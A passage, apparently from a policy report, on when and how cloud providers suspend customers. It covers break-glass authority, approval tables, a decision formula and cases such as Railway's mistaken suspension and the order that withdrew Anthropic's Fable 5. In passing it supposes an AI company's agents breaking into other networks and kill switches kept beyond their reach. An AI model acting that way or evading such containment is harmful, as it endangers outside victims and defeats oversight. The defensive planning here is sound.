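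The engineer's power to impose new blocks can lapse at the end of the shift, but the existing block on the customer stays until somebody decides to renew or lift it. If it expired automatically at 6 a.m., the attack might start again. An alarm an hour before that decision is due would remind somebody to make it.

A log helps only if it records what the person did and nobody can quietly change it. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record of someone opening a general administrator session shows almost nothing about what they did next. Narrow tools leave much better records, such as an entry showing that a named engineer blocked 40 listed machines at 2:21 a.m. NIST's catalog includes storing logs on write-once media and requiring two people to move or delete audit records.

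Alerts should go out automatically, because an engineer may forget to send them during an attack. AWS recommends an alarm whenever anyone uses a break-glass role, and a plan for informing other teams, leadership and customers. For a suspension, the alert should also reach the executive responsible for the account and the on-call lawyer, who has to check the suspension notice and preserve evidence. The engineer wouldn't wait for either of them to reply before acting.

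Microsoft says an organization should review every use of an emergency account afterward to determine whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. At Google, according to Barrett and colleagues, a team might review the past week's breakglass events at its weekly meeting. A week is too long for a customer whose machines are offline, so the provider could decide the next morning whether to continue the block, and judge at the weekly meeting whether the engineer was right to impose it.

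Microsoft recommends drills at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. A provider can't practice on a paying customer, but it can suspend a test account with a few hundred machines. The drill should include phoning the deputy executive at night, because that step is the most likely to fail.

### Who may order what

The table below shows how a provider could set out emergency authority. It is illustrative and doesn't describe any company's actual rules.

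| Action | Suspected violation, no current harm | Attack on outsiders, limited damage | Damage spreading fast, or provider's platform at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outbound traffic from named machines (reversible in minutes) | Trust-and-safety analyst, after notice | On-call engineer | On-call engineer |
| Stop named machines and keep their disks (reversible in hours, some work lost) | Trust-and-safety manager, after notice | Incident commander | On-call engineer and a second person on shift |
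| Suspend the whole account (reversible in hours or days) | Senior executive, after legal review | Executive on duty and lawyer on call | Incident commander and a second person on shift |
| Delete data or terminate the contract (hard or impossible to reverse) | Senior executive, after legal review | Senior executive, after legal review | Senior executive, after legal review |

Steps need less approval when they are smaller and more reversible, or when the danger is greater. The bottom row is the same throughout because deleting a customer's data doesn't stop an attack any faster than shutting down their machines does, so nobody needs emergency power to delete data.

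In the 2 a.m. case, the engineer blocks the attacking machines alone. If the attack resumes from other machines in the same account, the damage is spreading, so the case moves to the right-hand column. The engineer and a colleague stop the new machines. If that fails too, the incident commander suspends the account.

An executive would probably object most to letting two people on a night shift take a major customer offline (third row, right-hand cell). The provider can make this more acceptable by alerting the executive at once and letting them reverse the order. A provider that still finds it unacceptable can require the executive's approval first, but it should measure how long its executives take to answer the phone at night.

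The table has no column for revenue. A customer's size affects how much harm a mistake would do, but the people who write the table can account for that when they set the limits, and an engineer on a night shift shouldn't have to. Severity grades also need to rest on checkable facts, such as the number of victims or whether new machines have joined the attack, because a nervous employee could otherwise avoid responsibility by choosing a lower grade.

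### When to act first

Suppose the staff on duty must either act now or wait for full approval. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm they avoid by acting now instead of waiting, and C the harm a mistaken suspension would cause.

If they wait, they lose H when the threat is real and nothing when it isn't, so the expected loss is p × H. If they act and the threat is real, they avoid H. If they act and it isn't, they lose C, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Acting first is better when

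p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (H + C).

If the harm prevented (H) is $500 million and the cost of a mistaken suspension (C) is $20 million, both invented for the example, the threshold is 20 ÷ 520, or about 4%. If a reversible step such as a traffic block would prevent the same harm but cost only $2 million when mistaken, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ 502, or about 0.4%. If the block prevented only half the harm, the threshold would still be only about 0.8%. In this example, the size of C matters more than how complete the smaller measure is, which is a good argument for building small measures in advance.

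The same arithmetic can be applied to what Colonial Pipeline's chief executive told the Senate. A one percent chance that attackers had reached the control network justifies a shutdown only if the harm avoided is at least 99 times the harm a mistaken shutdown would cause.

H depends on how slow the normal approval is. Suppose the $500 million of harm builds up evenly over six hours, the time it takes to reach everyone who has to approve. If the provider cut the approval time to 30 minutes, H would fall to about $42 million and the threshold for a full suspension would rise to about 32%. A provider with a fast normal process therefore has much less need for emergency authority.

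The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that someone can estimate p. Nobody at 2 a.m. can tell a 0.4% chance from a 4% chance.
- It offers only two options. Waiting ten minutes for one more log might be better than either.
- Low thresholds produce many false alarms. Out of 26 cases exactly at the 4% threshold, a provider would on average be wrong in 25. Those mistakes would cost $500 million, the same as the harm it avoided in the other case. In practice customers would leave long before the 25th mistake, so C rises with each one.
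- A justified suspension also hurts the customer's innocent users. Strictly, their losses should come off H.
- Outsiders bear most of H, while the customer, its users and the provider share C. A provider that counted only its own losses would probably wait too long.
- Somebody could fake complaints to get a rival blocked, and a low threshold makes that easier.
- As H grows, the threshold approaches zero. An analyst who can imagine a large enough catastrophe could justify suspending almost anyone.

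Most of these problems are worse when somebody applies the formula during an emergency, so it is more useful for choosing, in advance, a trigger that staff can check. The trigger for a traffic block could require complaints from two unrelated victims, logs that match the customer's machines, no security test on record, and no innocent explanation from the customer's emergency contact within 15 minutes. Requiring evidence of an actual attack helps keep staff from acting on an imagined catastrophe, and requiring unrelated victims makes complaints harder to fake, though not impossible. The provider would still have to check past cases to see how often the trigger was right.

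### Google's red button, June 2025

Google Cloud had a worldwide outage on June 12, 2025, and staff ended it with a switch that Google had built in advance. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduced Google's full incident report in its notice, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. On May 29 Google had added a feature to it, with a "red button" to turn off that part of the system. The new code couldn't handle blank fields. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change containing blank fields spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

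| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and started preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | They had finished rolling it out, and smaller regions were starting to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public report |
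| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control had recovered in us-central1, one of the largest regions |

Even a button that Google had built beforehand took about 15 minutes to get ready and up to 15 more to roll out. Recovery in us-central1 took longer because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and engineers had to slow the restarts. Some products took even longer to recover. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects ended after 6 p.m., more than seven hours after they began.

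Google's report gives no separate time for approval, and there was probably little to approve. The button turned off a feature that was already crashing, so C was close to zero and almost any level of confidence justified pressing it. A cloud provider's staff would have much more to consider before suspending a customer. The provider can still prepare the same way, by building and testing a control whose only function is to block outbound traffic from chosen machines.

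The first public report was late because the outage also took down the page where Google publishes such reports. Google has since promised to keep its monitoring and communication systems running when the rest of Google Cloud is down. A provider suspending a major customer would likewise need phone lists and contact records that stay available when its own cloud is down.

### How these procedures fail

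Emergency tools can fail because they depend on the system that is broken. This is the best-documented kind of failure because companies have to explain their outages. Cloudflare uses its own security products to protect its internal tools, so a network failure can lock out the people trying to repair it. Before the 2025 outages, only a handful of people could use its emergency routes, which reached few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup routes to 18 key services and had tested its procedures in an April 7 drill with more than 200 staff.

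Google had a similar problem on October 20, 2026, when a cable fault cut the power to a UK data center. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a wrongly configured controller detected voltage on a line that staff had disconnected for repairs, and so never started the backup generators. Staff tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the same controller blocked the command. The batteries held about five minutes of power and ran out before staff could finish switching to the standby supply. That supply restored power about an hour after the fault, and the disruption lasted just over six hours.

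The staff seem to have known what to do and to have been authorized to do it. Google has since added manual steps to the site's emergency procedure for staff to take while the batteries last, and the team now practices the procedure twice per shift. The usual safeguard against this kind of failure is an emergency route that doesn't depend on the normal systems. Microsoft tells customers to use a different login method for emergency accounts than for normal ones, and AWS tells them to create emergency accounts in advance because the systems that create accounts may also be down. Similarly, a provider's kill switch for a customer shouldn't run on machines that the customer's agents could reach.

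Misuse by insiders is harder to guard against, because the safeguards also slow down honest staff. A narrow tool limits what one person can do, and requiring a second person for larger steps limits it further. Two people can still collude, so NIST suggests rotating who pairs with whom. Google also requires staff to link certain actions to a case number, so software can check that a support worker who opened a customer's payment details was handling that customer's case. A suspension tool could make the same check and refuse to block machines belonging to anyone but the customer named in the complaint, which would also catch typing errors.

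Reviewers from the same team catch misuse that an outsider would miss, such as a colleague who keeps opening a resource they don't need. Barrett and colleagues add that a central team is better at spotting an attacker who compromises one group after another, since each group sees only a couple of odd events.

Google Cloud now lets customers use software, including AI agents, to approve requests for temporary access by checking them against a ticket. Such software is good for confirming that a case exists and that the right customer owns the machines, but it is a poor substitute for a person's judgment about whether to suspend, as the mistaken automated action against Railway suggests.

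Overuse starts when staff find the emergency route more convenient than the normal one. AWS gives the example of staff who make changes directly because the normal process is slower. On a trust-and-safety team, an analyst might use the emergency block on an ordinary spam case to avoid waiting 24 hours for a reply. Barrett and colleagues warn that breakglass can become an everyday event and that reviewers can start approving its use without scrutiny. They recommend treating frequent use as a sign that staff lack a proper tool for the job. If analysts often use the emergency block for spam, the provider should probably shorten the ordinary deadline for those cases.

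Staff who fear blame don't use the procedure when they should. An engineer who wrongly blocks a large customer will have to explain it by morning, while one who waits can say they were still investigating and share the blame with everyone else who waited. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer asked to approve a suspicious request may not feel able to refuse a manager standing at their desk, and suggest letting approvers refer such requests to a security team afterwards. In a suspension, the manager might be asking the engineer to unblock a valuable customer.

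A written trigger relieves some of this pressure because the engineer can point to a rule that senior people signed. The provider can also promise not to discipline anyone who followed the trigger in good faith, and judge decisions by what the person knew at the time. Colonial's chief executive did something similar when he defended his staff's pipeline shutdown to Congress.

The weekly review should also cover the nights when the trigger conditions were met and nobody acted. If it covers only blocks, staff will soon learn that their decisions are reviewed only when they act. An engineer who can read in past reviews that colleagues kept their jobs after blocking a customer by mistake will probably act sooner than one who has only the written promise.

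## Mistaken suspensions and how they are reversed

An engineer who blocks the wrong customer needs a quick way to undo it. Google's mistaken suspension of the hosting company Railway in May 2026 is the best-documented case involving a large customer. Google restored the account within about 20 minutes, but Railway needed the rest of the night to get its service working again.

### Railway, May 19, 2026

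Railway had been moving much of its infrastructure off Google Cloud since 2024, after earlier trouble there, but it was still a substantial customer. *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026) reports that Railway spent an eight-figure sum with Google each year, and The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* puts the figure at about $2 million a month. Google did not contact Railway before its automated action, according to Khanduri and De Arkland.

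| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures and alerts its on-call engineers |
| 22:19 | The engineers identify the suspension as the cause |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its Google account manager |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but every machine is still stopped and the disks are unreachable |
| 22:35 | Railway's stored network routes begin to expire |
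| 23:09 | The first disk comes back |
| 23:54 | All the disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 01:30 to 01:38 | Machines begin to recover and network traffic flows again |
| 02:55 | Users can open Railway's dashboard |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

The suspension most likely took effect by 22:10, so Railway was locked out for about 19 minutes. Khanduri and De Arkland give a start time of 22:20, which their own timeline contradicts. That time probably comes from Railway's interim notice, *What we know so far* (2026), where Railway wrote "around 22:20".

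It is also unclear how quickly Google responded. Angelo Saraceno, an engineer at Railway, told Sharwood that Google's support team took an hour to engage and that Railway's contacts there "were confused". Railway's status page recorded a direct escalation to Google at 22:43, 14 minutes after Google had restored access. In the online discussion of Khanduri and De Arkland's report, a Railway employee wrote that Google took a while to work out what was happening, even though Railway had an account representative and a customer success manager.

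These accounts are consistent if somebody at Google lifted the suspension quickly and Railway then waited most of an hour for help with its stopped machines. The first disk came back 47 minutes after the ticket. Google may also have noticed the mistake itself and started reversing it before anyone read Railway's ticket, since seven minutes is very fast for a response to a support request. In that case, Railway's size and connections mattered less than they seemed.

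### Why recovery took all night

Google could stop everything in the account with one action, but disks, machines and networking each needed separate recovery. The disks took 85 minutes to recover after Google restored access, and the network took about three hours. When they published, Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting for Google to confirm whether the network delay was on its side.

Railway's own recovery added several more hours. Its staff brought machines back in stages and paused new deployments, because a large backlog of work could have overwhelmed the platform. The outage had also cleared Railway's stored data, so its systems sent a very large number of requests to GitHub, the code-hosting service. GitHub began limiting them at 02:47, which stopped some users from logging in.

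The outage spread to other clouds only after Google had lifted the suspension, because Railway's stored routes began to expire six minutes after it regained access. If Google had restored the machines that supplied those routes when it restored the account, many of the programs on AWS and on Railway's own hardware might have stayed online.

Railway accepted responsibility for the design that let this happen. The employee explained in the online discussion that Railway had kept its main database and API on Google Cloud partly to avoid running them on the platform they controlled. That was a reasonable precaution against a failure of Railway's own hardware, but it left the company exposed to a suspension. Railway now plans to use Google only as a backup. InfoQ adds that users couldn't retrieve their database backups during the outage because they needed the dashboard or API to do it.

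Some users were still offline when Railway declared the incident resolved. One wrote that their service had been down for more than 11 hours and came back only after they redeployed it by hand. IsDown's *Railway service disruption* (2026), a copy of Railway's status updates, shows that the company was redeploying any programs it found unhealthy and asking customers to redeploy the rest. A provider that estimates the harm from a mistaken suspension, for instance when setting an emergency trigger, should count these hours of downtime as well as the minutes before it restores access.

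### What Google has said since

Google does not appear to have explained the Railway suspension publicly, and Khanduri and De Arkland's report still carries a note that the report may change after Google's internal review. The closest thing to an explanation is in TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026), which does not attribute it to anyone. According to TechRadar, Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned the affected users that it might lock them out.

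That conflicts with Railway's account of getting no warning. Google may have emailed an address that nobody at Railway was reading, or it may have warned the accounts it suspected and then suspended Railway by mistake. Railway is also easy to misjudge because it runs software for millions of strangers. If one of them had been mining cryptocurrency on a Google machine, Google's software could have correctly detected mining in Railway's account but wrongly blamed Railway for it. But there is no public evidence that any Railway user was mining that day.

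Google's most recent statement on mistaken suspensions concerns a personal account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that on November 28 a developer lost his Google account while trying to verify his identity for one of the company's AI coding tools. His post reached millions of people, and Google restored the account within a day. On November 30 Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. It promised to let more people recover their accounts by text message. It also said it normally responds to misuse of its Gemini AI models by warning the user and disabling only that service.

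Text messages could help some cloud customers too, because the owner of a disabled Google account also loses access to their cloud projects. Google Cloud therefore advises customers to give every project more than one owner, since a project keeps running as long as one owner is active. A second owner wouldn't have protected Railway, because Google had suspended its whole production account. Google doesn't seem to have announced any new safeguard against that kind of mistake since May.

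### SSLMate's three suspensions

SSLMate, a small firm that manages website security certificates, needs its Google Cloud account to connect to its customers' accounts. Google has suspended the account three times. SSLMate's owner, Andrew Ayer, describes all three suspensions in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (agwa.name, 2025).

Google gave no notice of the first suspension, in 2024, and Ayer learned of it only when his customers' connections failed. Google's support staff told him to write from the email address on the account, but his message bounced because Google had disabled that address. They also asked for his project identification numbers, which he could see only by logging in. He eventually verified a phone number and got back in, but the next day an automated email told him that Google had restricted his access again. Twelve hours later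 Google told him it had reinstated his projects, though he couldn't open the console for another seven hours.

Google suspended SSLMate again on two consecutive Fridays in the fall of 2025. The first suspension ended almost as soon as Ayer logged in, and Google sent him emails saying it had reinstated his projects based on information he had provided. A week later he found most of his projects suspended and filed an appeal. On Sunday Google notified him by automated email that it had suspended his access completely. On Monday his blog post reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and Google restored most of the projects shortly afterwards. He never learned the reason for any of the suspensions.

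Publicity probably sped up the third reversal, though Google may just have reached the appeal on the next working day. Google says it usually answers appeals within two business days. Railway got its access back in minutes, far faster than SSLMate did, even if Google met its own target with SSLMate.

One SSLMate customer's connection kept working through every suspension, although it ran through the same suspended project as the others. Ayer didn't know why. Google's suspension must have missed something, which matters little for security certificates but would be serious if the project were running dangerous AI agents.

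### UniSuper: deletion instead of suspension

Google has made a worse mistake by deleting a customer's systems outright. About 615,000 members of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, couldn't log in to their accounts from April 29 to May 15, 2024, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff left a setting blank when they created a private cloud for the fund in early 2023. The system therefore set a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google sent no warning, because it warned customers only about deletions they had requested. DatacenterDynamics' *Google Cloud accidentally deleted UniSuper's private cloud subscription* reports that UniSuper and Google first said the mistake had deleted the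 fund's subscription. Google later said that it had deleted one of the fund's several private clouds, and that backups in Google's own storage had survived. Staff at both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the systems. A provider can avoid such a deletion after a suspension by requiring a person to approve any deletion scheduled for the suspended account.

### Whether to exempt large customers from automation

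Barring software from suspending large customers, an obvious response to the Railway case, may not prevent mistaken suspensions, because human reviewers can make the same mistakes. Google took a similar step in 2018, when it exempted established customers who paid offline from automatic suspension. The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) notes that the customer whose case prompted the change had blamed Google's reliance on automation and asked for "a human element". But Google said a person had already been involved. According to Tech Monitor, Google's software flagged the account and a person reviewed it before Google suspended it, then Google reversed the decision in less than an hour. The reviewer may have seen little beyond what the software had flagged, and would then have had no strong reason to disagree.

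Human review is practical when it covers only large customers. Suppose a sweep flags 2,000 accounts, ten of which belong to customers spending more than $1 million a year, and each review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing all 2,000 would take 500 hours, but reviewing the ten large accounts would take two and a half. Mistakes on those ten would also do the most damage.

The drawback of the exemption is that someone has to approve every emergency suspension of a large customer. If the AI company's agents were breaking into other networks at 2 a.m., software that could have stopped them in seconds would have to wait for a reviewer. Large accounts also have more machines to misuse, and thieves would have good reason to steal passwords for accounts that the software couldn't suspend without approval.

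A provider could avoid much of this trouble by letting software block traffic from a large customer's individual machines but not suspend the whole account. The software would still make mistakes, but staff could reverse them in minutes because the machines would keep running. Google says it takes a similar approach with Gemini, disabling one service and leaving the rest of the account alone.

Software could also give a person a short time, such as ten minutes, to object before it suspends the whole account. If nobody answered the alert, the suspension would go ahead after ten minutes, whereas requiring a person's approval would delay it until the provider reached someone. The time limit works only when somebody is awake to object, but somebody probably would have been when Google suspended Railway, at about 3 p.m. on a Tuesday in California, where Google has its headquarters.

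A provider can limit the damage from a bad rule by suspending flagged accounts in small batches. Google's May action covered many accounts, and its support staff may have been confused partly because many customers were asking about it at once. If Google had started with 20 small accounts and waited for complaints, it might have caught the mistake before suspending Railway. Some small customers would still have been suspended by mistake, so they would have needed a quick way to appeal.

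### What a reversal needs

A suspended customer has to be able to reach someone who can lift the suspension. A customer posting as MICHELA_BARRASSO asked for a manual review on Google's developer forum and was told that only the official appeal process could reverse a suspension. An account manager can help find the right person, but in most companies probably can't make the decision. For a major customer, the provider should have a named role on call that can lift the suspension and is at least as senior as the role that ordered it.

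That person also has to know who is asking. A thief who has taken over a customer's account would also want it restored, which is presumably why Google told Ayer to write from the address on his account. Large customers and their provider could agree on emergency contacts and a callback number in advance, and each keep the list somewhere a suspension wouldn't affect.

The provider then needs a plan for what to restore and in what order. Before it stops anything, its software should record which machines are running and how the customer's network is set up. Disks and networking have to come back before most machines are useful, and the customer should say which systems the others depend on. In Railway's case, the system that supplied network routes should have come first. The staff who practice suspending a test account should also practice restoring it, and time both.

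Recovery would be harder for an AI company with tens of thousands of chips. Its training runs would have to restart from the last saved version of the model, and the provider might have given the idle chips to another customer. Because chips are scarce, the provider should hold them until it decides the appeal.

Staff also need a record of why the software flagged the account. Without one, the person handling the appeal has to reconstruct the case while the customer is offline, and may lift the suspension without correcting the rule that caused it. That could explain why Google suspended SSLMate twice in eight days. When staff reverse a suspension, they should prevent the rule behind it from suspending that customer again until someone has checked the rule.

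Providers have a reason to tell customers less than they tell their own staff, because a detailed explanation could teach criminals how to avoid detection. They can still say which project the software flagged, for what kind of activity and when. With that information, Ayer could have checked his own logs and made a specific appeal.

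## When a government orders the cut-off

When a government orders a cut-off, the provider's staff have to establish that the order is genuine and lawful, work out what it covers, and find a way to comply. They no longer have to judge whether the customer deserves to be cut off. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from every customer, and companies that resold the models had to withdraw them within hours.

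### What staff have to check

The engineer in the 2 a.m. case might get a call from someone who claims to be a federal official and wants the AI company shut down. Hackers have posed as police officers making emergency requests, and Apple and Meta reportedly gave customer data to some of them in 2021. The engineer should ask for the order in writing and call back on a number the provider already has.

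If the order is genuine, a lawyer has to find out which law it rests on and whom it binds. An order addressed to the customer may not directly bind the provider. The EU's Digital Services Act lists what an order against illegal content must contain, including its legal basis, the reasons for it, the exact material it covers and how the order can be challenged. US officials don't have to follow that list, but it is a good guide to what a lawyer should ask for.

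The standard contracts at AWS and Google are unlikely to prevent a suspension, since they let the company act to comply with the law. A written order also leaves the provider much less to interpret than Microsoft had when it cut off Nayara Energy based on its own reading of EU sanctions. Deciding what to switch off is often harder, because officials write orders about people, companies and countries, and engineers have to work out which accounts, machines and models those orders cover.

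### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

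Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) has the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the source for the exact time of the government's letter. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserve the two companies' status notices. All times in the table are US Eastern.

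| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, evening | Amazon calls administration officials to share its report. At least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| Friday, June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
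| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The 90-minute deadline was therefore part of a demand made by phone. It passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running, and the formal order arrived almost three hours later. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's overview, says the letter set the deadline, but Axios's account is more detailed and fits the other times. Anthropic has written that the order took effect immediately. It posted its notice about three and a half hours after receiving the letter and has not said when it decided to comply.

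The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed Anthropic all morning without explaining their concern.

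Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the letter. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that he required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Treating access to a model as an export was new. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Lutnick relied on a 2018 law covering emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

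Anthropic might therefore have had a case in court, but it would have been arguing under threat of prosecution. It complied and objected publicly.

The order still let Americans use the models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. It also had to cut off its own foreign employees.

### What the cloud providers did

The letter bound Anthropic, and AWS acted at Anthropic's request. In its weekly roundup, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic had asked it on June 12 to revoke access for all users, and that every other model was unaffected. AWS didn't say there whether it thought the order was justified. It stopped selling two Anthropic models but didn't cut off the computing that Anthropic rents, so this was a much smaller step than suspending Anthropic as a customer.

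AWS would have had a harder decision if Anthropic had refused. Its lawyers would have had to determine whether AWS was itself exporting the models by selling access to foreign customers. US export rules also forbid companies from knowingly helping someone else violate them. The lawyers would probably have told AWS to stop.

Other companies that sold Fable 5 in their own products also followed Anthropic. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended the model across its Copilot coding assistant the same day. At GitLab, another coding platform, people who selected Fable 5 got error messages until staff removed it (GitLab, *Duo*, 2026). A model sold through several clouds stays available until all of them have cut it off. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether a supplier could still be routing requests to a suspended model, and to keep records of when they cut access.

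Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites a source who said that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among those who raised concerns with officials. Amazon has confirmed only that governments often ask its advice on security risks, and Nolan notes that it is unclear whether the White House had asked it to test the model. AWS kept selling Fable 5 for about a day after the call.

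AWS could presumably have stopped offering Fable 5 on its own, but the model would still have been available on Anthropic's site and rival clouds. That is a fair reason to go to the government instead. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic and competing models of its own, so people would have questioned its motives either way.

### Whether the order was right, and how it ended

Most of the evidence published since the order suggests it was an overreaction. When Anthropic retested the examples in Amazon's report, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an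 open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

The government may have known more than it disclosed. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China was already using the technique, but the outlet couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said nobody at the White House had raised this with the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

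The order's scope is harder to defend than the decision to act. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it barred even Canadians and Britons on Anthropic's staff from working on the models. He was one of several experts who support export controls on advanced AI but were puzzled by this one. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it was shut off.

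On June 26 Lutnick let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fortune (2026) reports that his letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft were to follow as quickly as possible. During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work.

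Lutnick attached conditions, and Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls without setting criteria for doing so. A cloud provider that sells these models has to plan for the controls to return, perhaps with less warning than on the evening of June 12.

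### TikTok, January 2025

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that gave the Chinese company ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok's US business. Without a sale, it would become illegal for app stores to distribute TikTok and for companies to host it. Violators faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who reached the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a host such as Oracle could in theory have owed around $850 billion.

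The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17. The outgoing Biden administration said that it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, who was due to take office on January 20. TikTok replied that its service providers needed a firmer assurance, and late on the evening of January 18 the app stopped working for American users. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores at about the same time. Oracle had reportedly prepared to start switching off servers that evening, but it's unclear whether Oracle or TikTok took the service down.

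TikTok was back within about 14 hours. On January 19 Trump wrote on social media that he would sign an order delaying the ban, and that companies that had helped keep TikTok running would not be liable. TikTok said it had reached an agreement with its service providers and thanked him for reassuring them. Trump wasn't yet president, so his post had no legal force.

On January 20 Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days and to write to the providers confirming that they faced no liability. Apple and Google didn't restore the app until February 13, reportedly after receiving such letters. They were much more cautious than Oracle, which faced the same law. They may have had less to lose by waiting, because people who already had the app could keep using it. Trump extended the delay several times, until investors including Oracle took over the US business in January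 2026.

The TikTok law was a much cruder tool than the letter to Anthropic. No official told Oracle to do anything that weekend. Congress had made hosting TikTok so expensive that nobody at Oracle needed to form a view about it. A promise not to punish anyone brought the service back, though a later administration might have tried to dispute that promise.

### What the law asks of providers

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which did not become law, is the closest a US state has come to imposing an emergency duty on cloud providers. It covered operators of very large computing clusters, defined partly by a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision common in AI training. When a customer bought enough computing to train one of the most expensive models, the operator would have had to identify the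 customer and ask what the computing was for. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything used to train or run models under that customer's control.

The bill required an operator to have that capability but did not set out when to use it or who could order its use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

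In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have let it bar or restrict cloud accounts in particular countries or held by particular foreigners. The rule would also have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalized it when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports. His January 2021 order, which called for the identity checks, stayed in place, but Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized the rule since.

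Such checks would have helped only a little in June 2026. They would have shown AWS which account holders were foreign, but Lutnick's order also covered a French engineer at an American company, whose nationality the cloud provider has no way of knowing.

The newer laws regulate the companies that develop advanced models. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have to comply if they develop such models, but neither law requires a cloud provider to stop a customer's workload.

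The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts the model on the market, not the company that rents it machines. If the Commission acted in the 2 a.m. case, it would most likely write to the AI company, and the cloud provider would hear about it from its customer, as AWS did from Anthropic.

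### Who may order computing stopped

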